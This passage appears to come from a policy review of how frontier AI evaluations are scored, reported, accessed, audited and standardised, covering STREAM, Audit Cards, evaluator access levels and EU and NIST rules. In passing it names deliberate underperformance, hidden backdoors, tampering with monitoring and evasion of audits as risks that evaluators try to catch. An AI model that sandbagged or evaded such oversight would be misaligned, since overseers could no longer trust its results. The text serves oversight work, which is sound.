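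The score also has to reflect how the agent reached its result. To calculate a safety score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. They weight low severity as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation, such as sorting some records incorrectly, in 20% of tasks scores 0.95. So does an agent that commits a high-severity violation, such as deleting a database, in 5% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. For the same reason, a standard should require evaluators to report the number of violations at each level of severity.

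### From a score to a decision

An evaluator can do all of this well and still not know whether the developer should release the model. Someone has to work out what the result implies about harm in the real world, compare that with a threshold, and decide what to do. The Network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, and evaluators who agree on every measurement can still disagree about these steps.

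For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that the model did about as well as human experts on tests of virology and related subjects but worse than the leading open models. This result is a reason for concern if the threshold is "as good as an expert", but not if it is "clearly more dangerous than what people can already download". More questions or a better grader would not settle which threshold is right.

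Decisions also depend on who has to prove what. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on the main outcome, but it could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. A developer would not have to act on these results if safeguards were required only when a study shows that its model helps novices. It would have to act if safeguards were required unless a study rules out such a doubling. Anthropic followed the second kind of rule when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without proof that the risk was high.

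A standard can require developers to settle these matters before they see the results. They should define the threshold by harm, comparison and unit, such as failures per task or per year, and state what happens if the result is inconclusive. UK AISI summarises similar advice from France's national AI evaluation institute, which is that evaluators should first establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This also saves money, because a study that could not change the decision may not be worth running.

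A shared method can't establish how much risk is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues cite one engineering standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000, while the aviation target is one catastrophe per billion flight hours. These figures use different units and reflect what people stand to gain and lose. A hospital hoping for faster drug research and an official working to prevent epidemics could agree that a model has a 1% chance of seriously helping an attacker and still disagree about releasing it. The developer earns money from the release, while most of the people an epidemic would harm have no say in it. That is a good reason for a public authority to set the limit for the gravest risks, even if companies and independent evaluators do the measuring.

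## What must be reported, and what access must evaluators have?

A public authority that sets a limit on risk usually sees only the results a developer chooses to publish. Reporting rules can give it more information while evaluators still disagree about methods. One evaluator might give every model the same prompt in the biology test, while another tunes the prompt for each model. A reporting rule allows both methods, rather than prescribing one, as long as the evaluators publish their prompts and explain their choices. Readers can then decide which score answers their question. Medical researchers took this approach with CONSORT.

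### STREAM's 28 criteria

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should include about benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities in their model reports, the documents that companies often publish with new models. Three members of the team separately extended an older checklist, then merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tested a near-final version on two real reports, and the team clarified the criteria in response.

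The 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting the fuller version. The information has to be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper, because readers should not have to assemble the evidence themselves.

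One criterion is that the developer report which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which the threshold is 60%, the score of science undergraduates on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. Because the questions are easier than laboratory work, a higher score would be only weak evidence of that skill, and the developer would need to test further.

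The criteria on interpretation go beyond what most scientific papers contain. Developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, predict how near-future models will perform, say how long they had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could get a full score by accurately describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The first version is also insufficient for red-teaming and uplift studies.

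### What three developers left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM, and were among the most detailed at the time.

| Group | Example of what STREAM requires | Finding |
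|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | A sample question and answer | None of the three gave one |
| Construction and grading | Any departure from the benchmark's usual method | OpenAI explained one such change clearly but not another |
| Elicitation | A detailed account of prompts, tools and computing budget | None gave full details |
| Performance | A measure of uncertainty | On a shared virology test, only Google labelled its confidence intervals |
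| Baseline | Human scores or another comparison | On the same test, OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and Google did not |
| Interpretation | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | None stated it concretely |

The comparison has 23 items rather than 28, apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by at least one developer for some test, and eight of those were met fully. No developer met the other seven. Counts for individual tests were lower. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

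Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The virology test asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later tested both models on a harder version that requires models to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that version after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have used it as a reference, but OpenAI could have mentioned that its easier format might hide progress.

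Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of the test.

All three scorers had helped write STREAM but still found that applying it required judgement. They discussed disagreements as a group and invited the companies to object before finalising the scores. The counts cover reporting in spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

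### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

A developer can describe a test fully and still not mention that it chose and paid the evaluator. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators complete a card stating who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

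*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that scores often reach readers without the setup behind them. It presents software that collects published results and traces each one through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark, a subset of its questions, and the metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The software also shows who reported each score and flags missing settings, sparse documentation, and differences between reports of the same result.

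Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 74% on the biology test in an outside evaluation, safely below the 80% threshold. The two cards might contain the following.

| Matter | Audit Card | Evaluation Card |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The developer chose the evaluator and provides half its income | An outside organisation reported the score |
| Scope | The result lapses if the developer fine-tunes the model | The 74% covers only the questions about recall |
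| Conditions | The evaluator had five days, with safeguards switched on | The limit on answer length is missing |
| Checks | The developer read the draft, but no outside expert did | A university reports 83% with a different prompt |

The Audit Card suggests that the model may have refused questions it could have answered, and that the evaluator had little time to check. The Evaluation Card shows that the score leaves out questions about failed experiments, and that another prompt may take the model over the threshold. Neither card would establish whether a high score means the model can give useful help in a laboratory.

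Evaluators rarely published the circumstances that Audit Cards cover. Staufer and colleagues gave 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 a score of 0 to 2 on each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. No evaluator stated what would make the findings out of date. The scores measure only disclosure, so evaluators could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed their work and explaining why.

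Evaluation Cards provides more recent and much broader evidence, from about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For ordinary benchmarks, the software checks only two settings, the limit on output length and the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. These figures may overstate what developers leave out, because the software may count a setting as missing when the developer published it somewhere the software did not collect from.

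Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Of 181 groups of results that several organisations had reported for the same metric, 94 contained differences above a 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error. On a test with 200 questions, two honest evaluators could easily differ by five points by chance if they drew different questions. A difference above the threshold is therefore a reason to look at the setups, but doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

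### What developers may withhold

Publishing everything about an evaluation would sometimes do harm. A model's best answer to a question about modifying a virus could help someone modify one. Published questions can end up in training data, and a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would help attackers. Developers may also want to protect commercially valuable elicitation methods.

These reasons justify withholding less than a developer might like. A developer can redact the name of a virus and the steps of a procedure from a test question and still show how hard the question is. Publishing one sample question creates far less risk of contamination than publishing all 500 questions in a test. A score, a margin of error or the number of days an evaluator had is unlikely to help an attacker.

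Under STREAM, a developer who withholds a sensitive detail should give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it in the model report. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for whole audits. The company's board, its relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while other staff and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes about redaction.

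For the biology test, a tiered rule could look like this:

- **Everyone:** the claim, scores with margins of error, model version, conditions, conflicts of interest, one sample question, and a list of what the developer withheld and why.
- **Vetted evaluators:** the full questions and answer key, prompts and transcripts, under rules on storage and further use.
- **The regulator or a government institute:** the same material, along with hazardous answers and details of weaknesses in the safeguards.

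The independent body has to state specifically what it checked and what it found. A statement such as "we reran 50 of the 200 questions with safeguards off and got scores within three points of the developer's" gives readers evidence they can rely on, while "we reviewed the elicitation" would tell them very little. The records also have to stay available to someone who can study them across companies. The US Common Criteria programme could not interpret its own pass rate because nondisclosure agreements protected the laboratories' records.

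Secrecy can also hide selective reporting. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on developers that published results only for models with safeguards on, which can understate how dangerous a model would be once someone finds a jailbreak. They also cite a company that compared its model with outdated scores for its competitors. A complete description of each published test would not reveal tests that the developer left out, so a standard should also require a list of every dangerous-capability evaluation the developer ran on the model, with a reason for each missing result.

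### What more access lets an evaluator find

An outside evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a capability or is refusing to show it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels, each adding to the one before.

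| Level | Access to the model | Main information added | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; versions trained without refusals; filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | Find obvious dangers and give basic assurance |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; probabilities of possible outputs | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Estimate capabilities more accurately and aim tests at weak points |
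| AL3 | Reading and changing the model's internal activity | Full internal reports and details of the training data | Search for hidden capabilities and deliberate underperformance |

Output probabilities are an example of what evaluators gain by moving from AL1 to AL2. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the 0.1% after a single prompt. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways.

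AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more. In 2025, evaluators often had less access than even AL1 provides. For example, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can feasibly provide AL2 and that it suits models much more capable than their predecessors, while AL1 may be enough for minor updates. The case for AL3 is based largely on work with open models, since no outside evaluator had piloted this kind of access on a closed model by January 2026.

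More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who has full details of the training data but can only prompt the model may still be unable to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour). An evaluator who gets hundreds of pages of documents but only three days will probably leave most of them unread.

Deeper access also carries risks for the developer. Evaluators can use output probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and a malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a cyberattack. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, and logging what they do. But if the logs include the test questions, the developer could train on them, so the contract should forbid such training.

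### What an auditor can conclude about a company

Even with AL3 access to one model, an evaluator would not learn about a more dangerous model that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore define their four AI Assurance Levels by how much an auditor can verify, rather than take on trust, about a company's systems and practices.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
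|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually weeks; $300,000–600,000 | Testers found no evidence that this system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
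| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable straight away, AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

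The example conclusions are useful because they are narrow. A company that passes an AAL-1 audit can say that a competent team looked for certain dangers for a few weeks and did not find them. At that level the auditor largely accepts the company's account of how it trains models, so the company cannot claim that the audit confirmed it. At AAL-2 the auditor checks a sample of the company's statements against records and interviews with staff, and so can discover that the company ignored its own release procedure or published only its favourable tests.

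### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An auditor with excellent access may still soften a finding to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but they note this isn't enough if the auditor hopes for more work or continued access. They recommend that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, that firms not audit companies they advise, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for an auditor with convenient terms.

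Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small field. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm with clients of equal size would need at least seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%, but there are few frontier developers. Many of the best-qualified experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts work on narrow technical questions if they disclose their holdings, and suggest that the limit on fees may have to be higher. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit.

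Developers describe the role of outsiders more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. Brundage and colleagues agree, but they would give assessors more control. The Forum describes developers as choosing when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look, and it repeatedly limits their use to "appropriate" contexts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. If a company refuses access without good reason, they think the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

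The Forum has practical reasons for caution. Few organisations can do this work securely, repeating a full set of tests is expensive, and an exact repeat may require confidential technology. The Forum suggests that assessors concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but the developer should not be the only one to choose those results, since it could steer the assessor away from a weak test.

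The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes three jobs that outsiders do. They may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. A biologist hired to write the developer's questions supplies expertise but has not independently checked the result. A developer that mentions "third-party assessment" in a model report should state which of these jobs the outsiders did.

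## What has been agreed so far, and with what force?

As of late 2026, evaluators agree on many everyday practices, such as defining what a test measures and recording the settings, but much less on how to measure danger. Most of the texts setting out this agreement are voluntary. The main exception is in the European Union, where the Commission can now fine developers who do not properly evaluate their riskiest models.

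### What experts accept

Few experts dispute that the science is immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field", but also describes outside audits as an emerging pillar of risk management. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, governments with very different approaches to regulation increasingly agree that today's evaluations fall short. This agreement gives rule-makers a reason to be cautious, but it does not supply any rules.

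Evals-Consensus began in early 2026 to find out which practices evaluators would accept. It used the Delphi method, in which people rate proposals anonymously, see the group's ratings, and then rate the proposals again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor or a large company to sway the others. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) compares the plan to a preregistered study and describes participants from policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice. By June, the project had launched its first guidance, along with a public statement of support from individuals and organisations in several countries, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

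Researchers announced in June 2026 that 121 participants in their Delphi study of evaluation practices had accepted 27 of 32 practices. The study appears to be Evals-Consensus because the method and date match, though the announcement does not use that name. Participants disagreed about data splits, piloting and checks before a run. These figures come from the announcement, not from a full report of the ratings.

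Experts can agree with the Network's strong warning against tuning and scoring on the same questions and still dispute a general rule that evaluators should split their data. An evaluator who gives every model one fixed prompt does no tuning, so there is nothing to split, and splitting a small test makes the final score less precise. Piloting doesn't suit every evaluation either, since a trial run uses little of the budget for multiple-choice questions but may use up much of it for tasks that take many hours. A count of accepted practices therefore doesn't distinguish bad advice from good advice that only applies in some cases.

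The starting list may also have favoured established methods. Reuel and colleagues reviewed the literature on evaluation practices and used the results in what appears to be the same Delphi study. Two reviewers worked on each step, and the team asked outside experts for comments, but it acknowledges that the review relied on highly cited work and may underrepresent newer or marginal views. People could also volunteer to participate through the Evals-Consensus website, which probably attracted specialists who already wanted standards. The acceptance of 27 practices is therefore good evidence that engaged specialists find them reasonable, but not that the practices make results more accurate.

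### NIST's zero draft and its benchmark guidance

In March 2025, NIST began a project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it hands over to the private committees that normally write them. One of the project's two topics is AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a high-level framework and says the field is developing too rapidly for a specific or technical standard.

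The outline's main contribution is a set of definitions. Evaluation is the broad term, meaning a documented judgement of how far something meets stated criteria. Testing is evaluation by a strict, repeatable procedure. Verification establishes whether a product meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it suits its intended use. If a school orders a biology tutor that can answer 80% of the 500 questions correctly, confirming the 80% verifies the tutor. Validating it means finding out whether it meets the school's needs, for example by checking whether pupils learn from it.

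A framework like this should last longer than instructions for a particular harness. But it leaves the choice of method to evaluators, so two of them could follow it and still produce scores that can't be compared.

The route to an official standard is long. NIST asked for comments on the outline by 12 September 2025. It then planned to write a full draft, invite more comments and submit the result to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. INCITS/AI would have to propose it to SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and SC 42 would have to take it up. After that, NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor and did not expect to maintain the text.

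The Frontier Model Forum (2025) welcomed the outline but asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It contrasted these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program takes one kind of image and gives a narrow range of answers, so an evaluator can specify in advance what to test. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do with biology or computer security. The Forum also wanted the standard to treat a model separately from the finished system, because a company may add filters and other safeguards before people use it.

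This is a sound argument for separate guidance, but the Forum also wanted NIST to draw on reports that the Forum had written with its member companies. NIST would need independent evidence that the practices in those reports work, or the standard might just describe what the largest developers already do.

NIST's other text, AI 800-2, gives more practical advice on benchmarks, which the Network later built on. NIST published it as a voluntary draft for public comment in January 2026. NIST was still seeking an agreed vocabulary in August, after it had issued this detailed advice, so evaluators can apparently improve a procedure while they still disagree about what to call it.

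### From San Diego to Seoul

The Network's text came out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, which NIST's AI centre hosted alongside a large machine learning conference. Government institutes, companies and technical organisations compared their methods for automated evaluation. AISI reported growing agreement on core principles. Participants agreed, for example, that evaluators should test whole AI systems, not only the models inside them, but had not settled how to do it.

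NIST (2026) emphasised American influence, saying that the preliminary consensus reflected many of its AI centre's own efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2, and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The United Kingdom, which coordinates the Network in 2026, planned to turn the discussions into more detailed guidance after another meeting at the India AI Impact Summit.

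In July 2026 the Network's members met in Seoul with industry leaders and civil society organisations. The Network completed its first best-practice document around the same time, according to AISI. The members include the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and their agreement makes it easier for an evaluator in one country to use work from another. But the same American centre helped to shape both the Network's document and NIST's draft, so they are not independent findings.

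The Network's document (NAAIMES, 2026) also does not explain how to build a new evaluation. For agents, it refers readers to sources including AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol.

Members have since published the guidance for their own audiences. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* presents it to outside evaluators and to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Canada's innovation department, ISED, has added advice on reporting. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to describe the context of a test in enough detail for readers to judge how far the results apply elsewhere. Neither publication makes the guidance compulsory.

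### What gives a text force

| Text | Author | Status in late 2026 | Direct legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Experts working with the European Commission | In use by companies that sign the Code | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |
| AI 800-2 | NIST | Draft published for comment in January 2026 | None |
| Zero draft on AI testing | NIST, for later work by ISO and IEC | Outline published in 2025 | None |
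| Network document | Government institutes | Published in July 2026 | None |
| Evals-Consensus guidance | Experts, through a Delphi study | Launched by June 2026 | None |
| White House accord | US government and six companies | Signed in September 2026 | None |

The European Code has legal weight because it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Appendix 3 contains the commitments on model evaluation, including those on validity, elicitation and qualified staff. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

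The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. For many dangerous capabilities, evaluators have not agreed on one. The Commission will have to decide which methods are good enough, and a developer accused of poor testing could cite the Network's document or AI 800-2 in its defence. If the Commission accepted that defence, a voluntary text would gain some indirect force.

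The EU is setting up other sources of advice. In June 2026 the digest reported that the Commission had appointed the AI Act's scientific panel, whose work includes methods for assessing risk. European standards bodies are also writing harmonised standards under the Act. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, which is a stronger legal benefit than ordinary guidance provides.

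The Commission also has to keep its demands proportionate. In a *Science* article described in the February digest, experts from the EU's AI Office and other institutions propose that regulators check whether an evaluation is suitable for its purpose and necessary, then weigh its burden against its effectiveness. If a three-day automated test showed that a small model knew almost no biology, a months-long laboratory trial might still be suitable, but it would probably not be necessary. If the automated test gave an ambiguous result for a leading model, the longer trial would be easier to justify.

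US federal policy relies on promises from companies. In late September 2026, President Trump presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The government also has a voluntary testing framework that it has not made public. Keeping the framework secret can protect dangerous test questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the methods are sound or whether every company faces the same test.

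A company that breaks a voluntary public commitment may still lose customers or staff, and a buyer can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. Public commitments are easier to enforce if they are specific. A company that promises only to "use an independent auditor" can pick almost any firm and any scope, but outsiders can check whether it has kept a promise to publish the auditor's access, fees and main findings.

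### What an auditor can check without an accepted method

Illinois and California have their own audit laws. Such laws are difficult to apply in practice because AI auditors must decide whether a model is too dangerous without the kind of detailed rules that accountants use to check a company's books.

NIST's distinction between verification and validation helps here. An auditor can often verify that a developer did what it promised, even when nobody can validate the test as a measure of danger. If a developer promised to add safeguards when its model reached 80% on the biology test, the auditor could check:

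- whether the company set the threshold before it saw the score
- whether it tested the model it later released, with the promised tools and settings
- whether the records include every run or only the favourable ones
- whether the published score matches the saved answers
- whether the company added the safeguards if the model reached 80%

The auditor could also rerun part of the test. But none of this would show that 80% is the right threshold, or that a model below it is safe. The outline acknowledges that evaluators cannot assess some characteristics rigorously enough for a high-assurance audit.

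Auditing companies against their own promises also rewards vague promises. A company that commits to "appropriate testing" is harder to fault than one that commits to 60 hours of elicitation. The law could reduce this problem by requiring specific commitments. An auditor could also publish separate conclusions on whether the company kept its promises and whether those promises were adequate. The second conclusion would be a professional opinion, and the auditor should explain the evidence and any disagreement behind it.

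Brundage and colleagues would give auditors a standard process but let them choose their methods, metrics and criteria. This allows an auditor to use a better test than the company's own. But two competent auditors may then reach different conclusions about the same model, so a penalty based on their verdict could seem arbitrary. Until evaluators agree on methods, regulators have a firmer basis for penalising missing records, false statements and broken commitments than for penalising a particular score. They could still require precautions when the evidence is uncertain, as long as the law says so in advance.

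In its comments to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum asked for a clear distinction between tests that help a company develop a product and tests of whether the product conforms to a standard. A developer looking for faults can change its test every day, but an auditor whose findings may lead to a fine has to use a procedure that the company could have known about beforehand.

### Who writes the rules?

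Governments, developers and independent evaluators have all written guidance, and each group has something the others lack. Governments can make rules binding and consider the interests of people who will never use the product, but they often depend on companies for information. Dave and colleagues note that regulators cannot directly observe a model's true capabilities and have to act on public scores, incident reports and news coverage.

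Developers have the most experience testing unreleased models. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports that people in industry rely heavily on internal evaluations and update them with evidence from users and red-teaming, but rarely share these practices. Outsiders who don't know these practices may base a standard on academic benchmarks that companies no longer consider important.

Some of this experience reaches the public through company guidance. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends involving subject experts throughout a safety evaluation, because a test built on a misunderstanding of the risk will be less effective. OpenAI's evaluation playbook, published in May 2026, gives advice close to the Network's on stating and supporting the claim behind a test. When a developer and a group of government institutes give similar advice,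 it is probably practical. But it may be weaker than the public would want, since developers have little reason to propose rules that would delay their products.

Independent evaluators have concentrated on the terms of their work. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter covers outside teams that work inside a company for an extended period, an arrangement that several company leaders had just endorsed. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods, findings and access. They also believe an evaluation organisation should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

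The letter's signatories also want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements. This would make it harder for a company to present the most reassuring opinion as the only one. It would also create more work for evaluation organisations, some of whose leaders signed the letter. The proposal may well be right, but a government that adopts it should consider the cost and whether the available experts would be more useful elsewhere.

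The AI Evaluator Forum has also written AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluation. It covers access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest. According to Dave and colleagues' reference list, the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. Official support can give a private text wide influence before any legislature debates it.

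All three groups have said much less about who may change a test. *Between Rigor and Reality* finds no established norms for when to revise, retire or supplement a benchmark, and calls on companies and academics to develop them together.

### Rules without public debate

Abdu and Jacobs criticise treating evaluations as standards without public deliberation. A researcher may design a test to answer a narrow question. If companies then report results from that test with every new model, and regulators treat a good score as evidence of safety, the test in effect becomes a public rule.

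The designers of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, had to decide which groups to include, which stereotypes to test and what counts as a fair answer. Those choices are reasonable in a research paper, where other people can disagree. If a government used BBQ to decide which models a hospital could buy, the same choices would affect patients who may face kinds of discrimination that the test leaves out. Better grading or a narrower margin of error would not correct those omissions.

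Defenders of the current process can reply that much of it is open. NIST invites public comments and publishes them, Evals-Consensus consulted people from many fields, and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting. Public debate also takes time, and if officials waited for it before writing any guidance, developers would go on choosing their own tests in private.

This is a good defence of voluntary guidance, particularly on technical matters. The public has little reason to debate whether an evaluator should save the model's answers or check that an empty response fails. The defence is weaker for a binding threshold. Reading a draft and writing a useful comment takes time and expertise, so most responses to an open consultation may still come from companies and specialists. And people who agree on how to measure bias may disagree about how much of it a public service should tolerate,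 which is a political question.

The more a standard decides who bears a risk, the more public debate a regulator could require before making it binding. Specialists could settle how to shuffle the answer options in the biology test. But a decision to allow a release with a 1% chance of seriously helping an attacker would need a public hearing, published reasons and a way to challenge it. When officials adopt a test that researchers designed for something else, they should explain why it suits the new purpose.

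### How to tell whether a standard works

In January 2026 NIST published a report on evaluating the effects of AI standards. A standard may attract hundreds of signatories and still change very little. A reporting rule reduces harm only if evaluators adopt it and publish better information, readers understand that information, and someone makes a better decision as a result. Any of these steps could fail, so researchers should measure each one separately.

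Comparing reporting before and after developers adopt a rule can mislead, because reporting may have been improving anyway. Suppose the share of published results with full settings rises from 10% to 50% among developers that adopt the rule, and from 10% to 30% over the same period among those that do not. A fairer estimate of the rule's effect is then 20 percentage points, not 40. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same rate without the rule, but developers who already planned to publish more may be the first to adopt it.

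An experiment would give stronger evidence about rules of method. Researchers could plant ten known faults in a benchmark, such as wrong answers and a grader that accepts empty replies, and ask 40 teams to check it. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would get the standard's checklist. If those teams found seven faults on average and the others found five, with a standard deviation of two in each group, the checklist's estimated benefit would be two faults, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 3.3. The experiment would not show whether teams use the checklist as carefully a week before a product launch.

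Researchers could also ask several teams to evaluate the same model before and after a standard takes effect. If the spread in their scores falls from 15 points to five, the standard has probably made the results more reproducible. But the teams could all be making the same mistake, so some of them should use an independent method.

A standard can have side effects because developers and customers respond to it. To study this, Dave and colleagues simulated six AI companies and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. They compared each benchmark score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most closely matched what the benchmark measured. A large positive gap meant that the model satisfied those customers less than its score suggested.

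In the simulation, keeping benchmark questions and their weighting private narrowed this gap for most benchmarks but widened it for a few. Real companies and customers may behave differently, and the team presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. The results do suggest that anyone studying a secrecy rule should look at many benchmarks, because the gap could narrow on average while widening for some.

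The effect on decisions is harder to measure. Suppose developers add safeguards after 10% of evaluations in one year and after 20% in the next, when a new standard is in force. The standard may have helped them notice more dangers, or the newer models may simply be more dangerous. To separate these explanations, researchers could prepare two reports on the same model, one that follows the standard and one that doesn't, and give each of a group of experienced officials one of the two at random. The officials would then say whether the evidence justified a release. If more of those who read the report that follows the standard noticed a missing safeguard, the standard would have improved decisions as well as reports.

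This kind of research depends on good records from before the standard took effect. Reuel and colleagues' count of missing settings could serve as a baseline if later researchers count in the same way. Better still, the bodies that issue a standard could agree to introduce it for some evaluators a few months before others, in random order. Researchers could then measure the standard's effect by comparing the two groups during the delay, and all evaluators would eventually get the standard.
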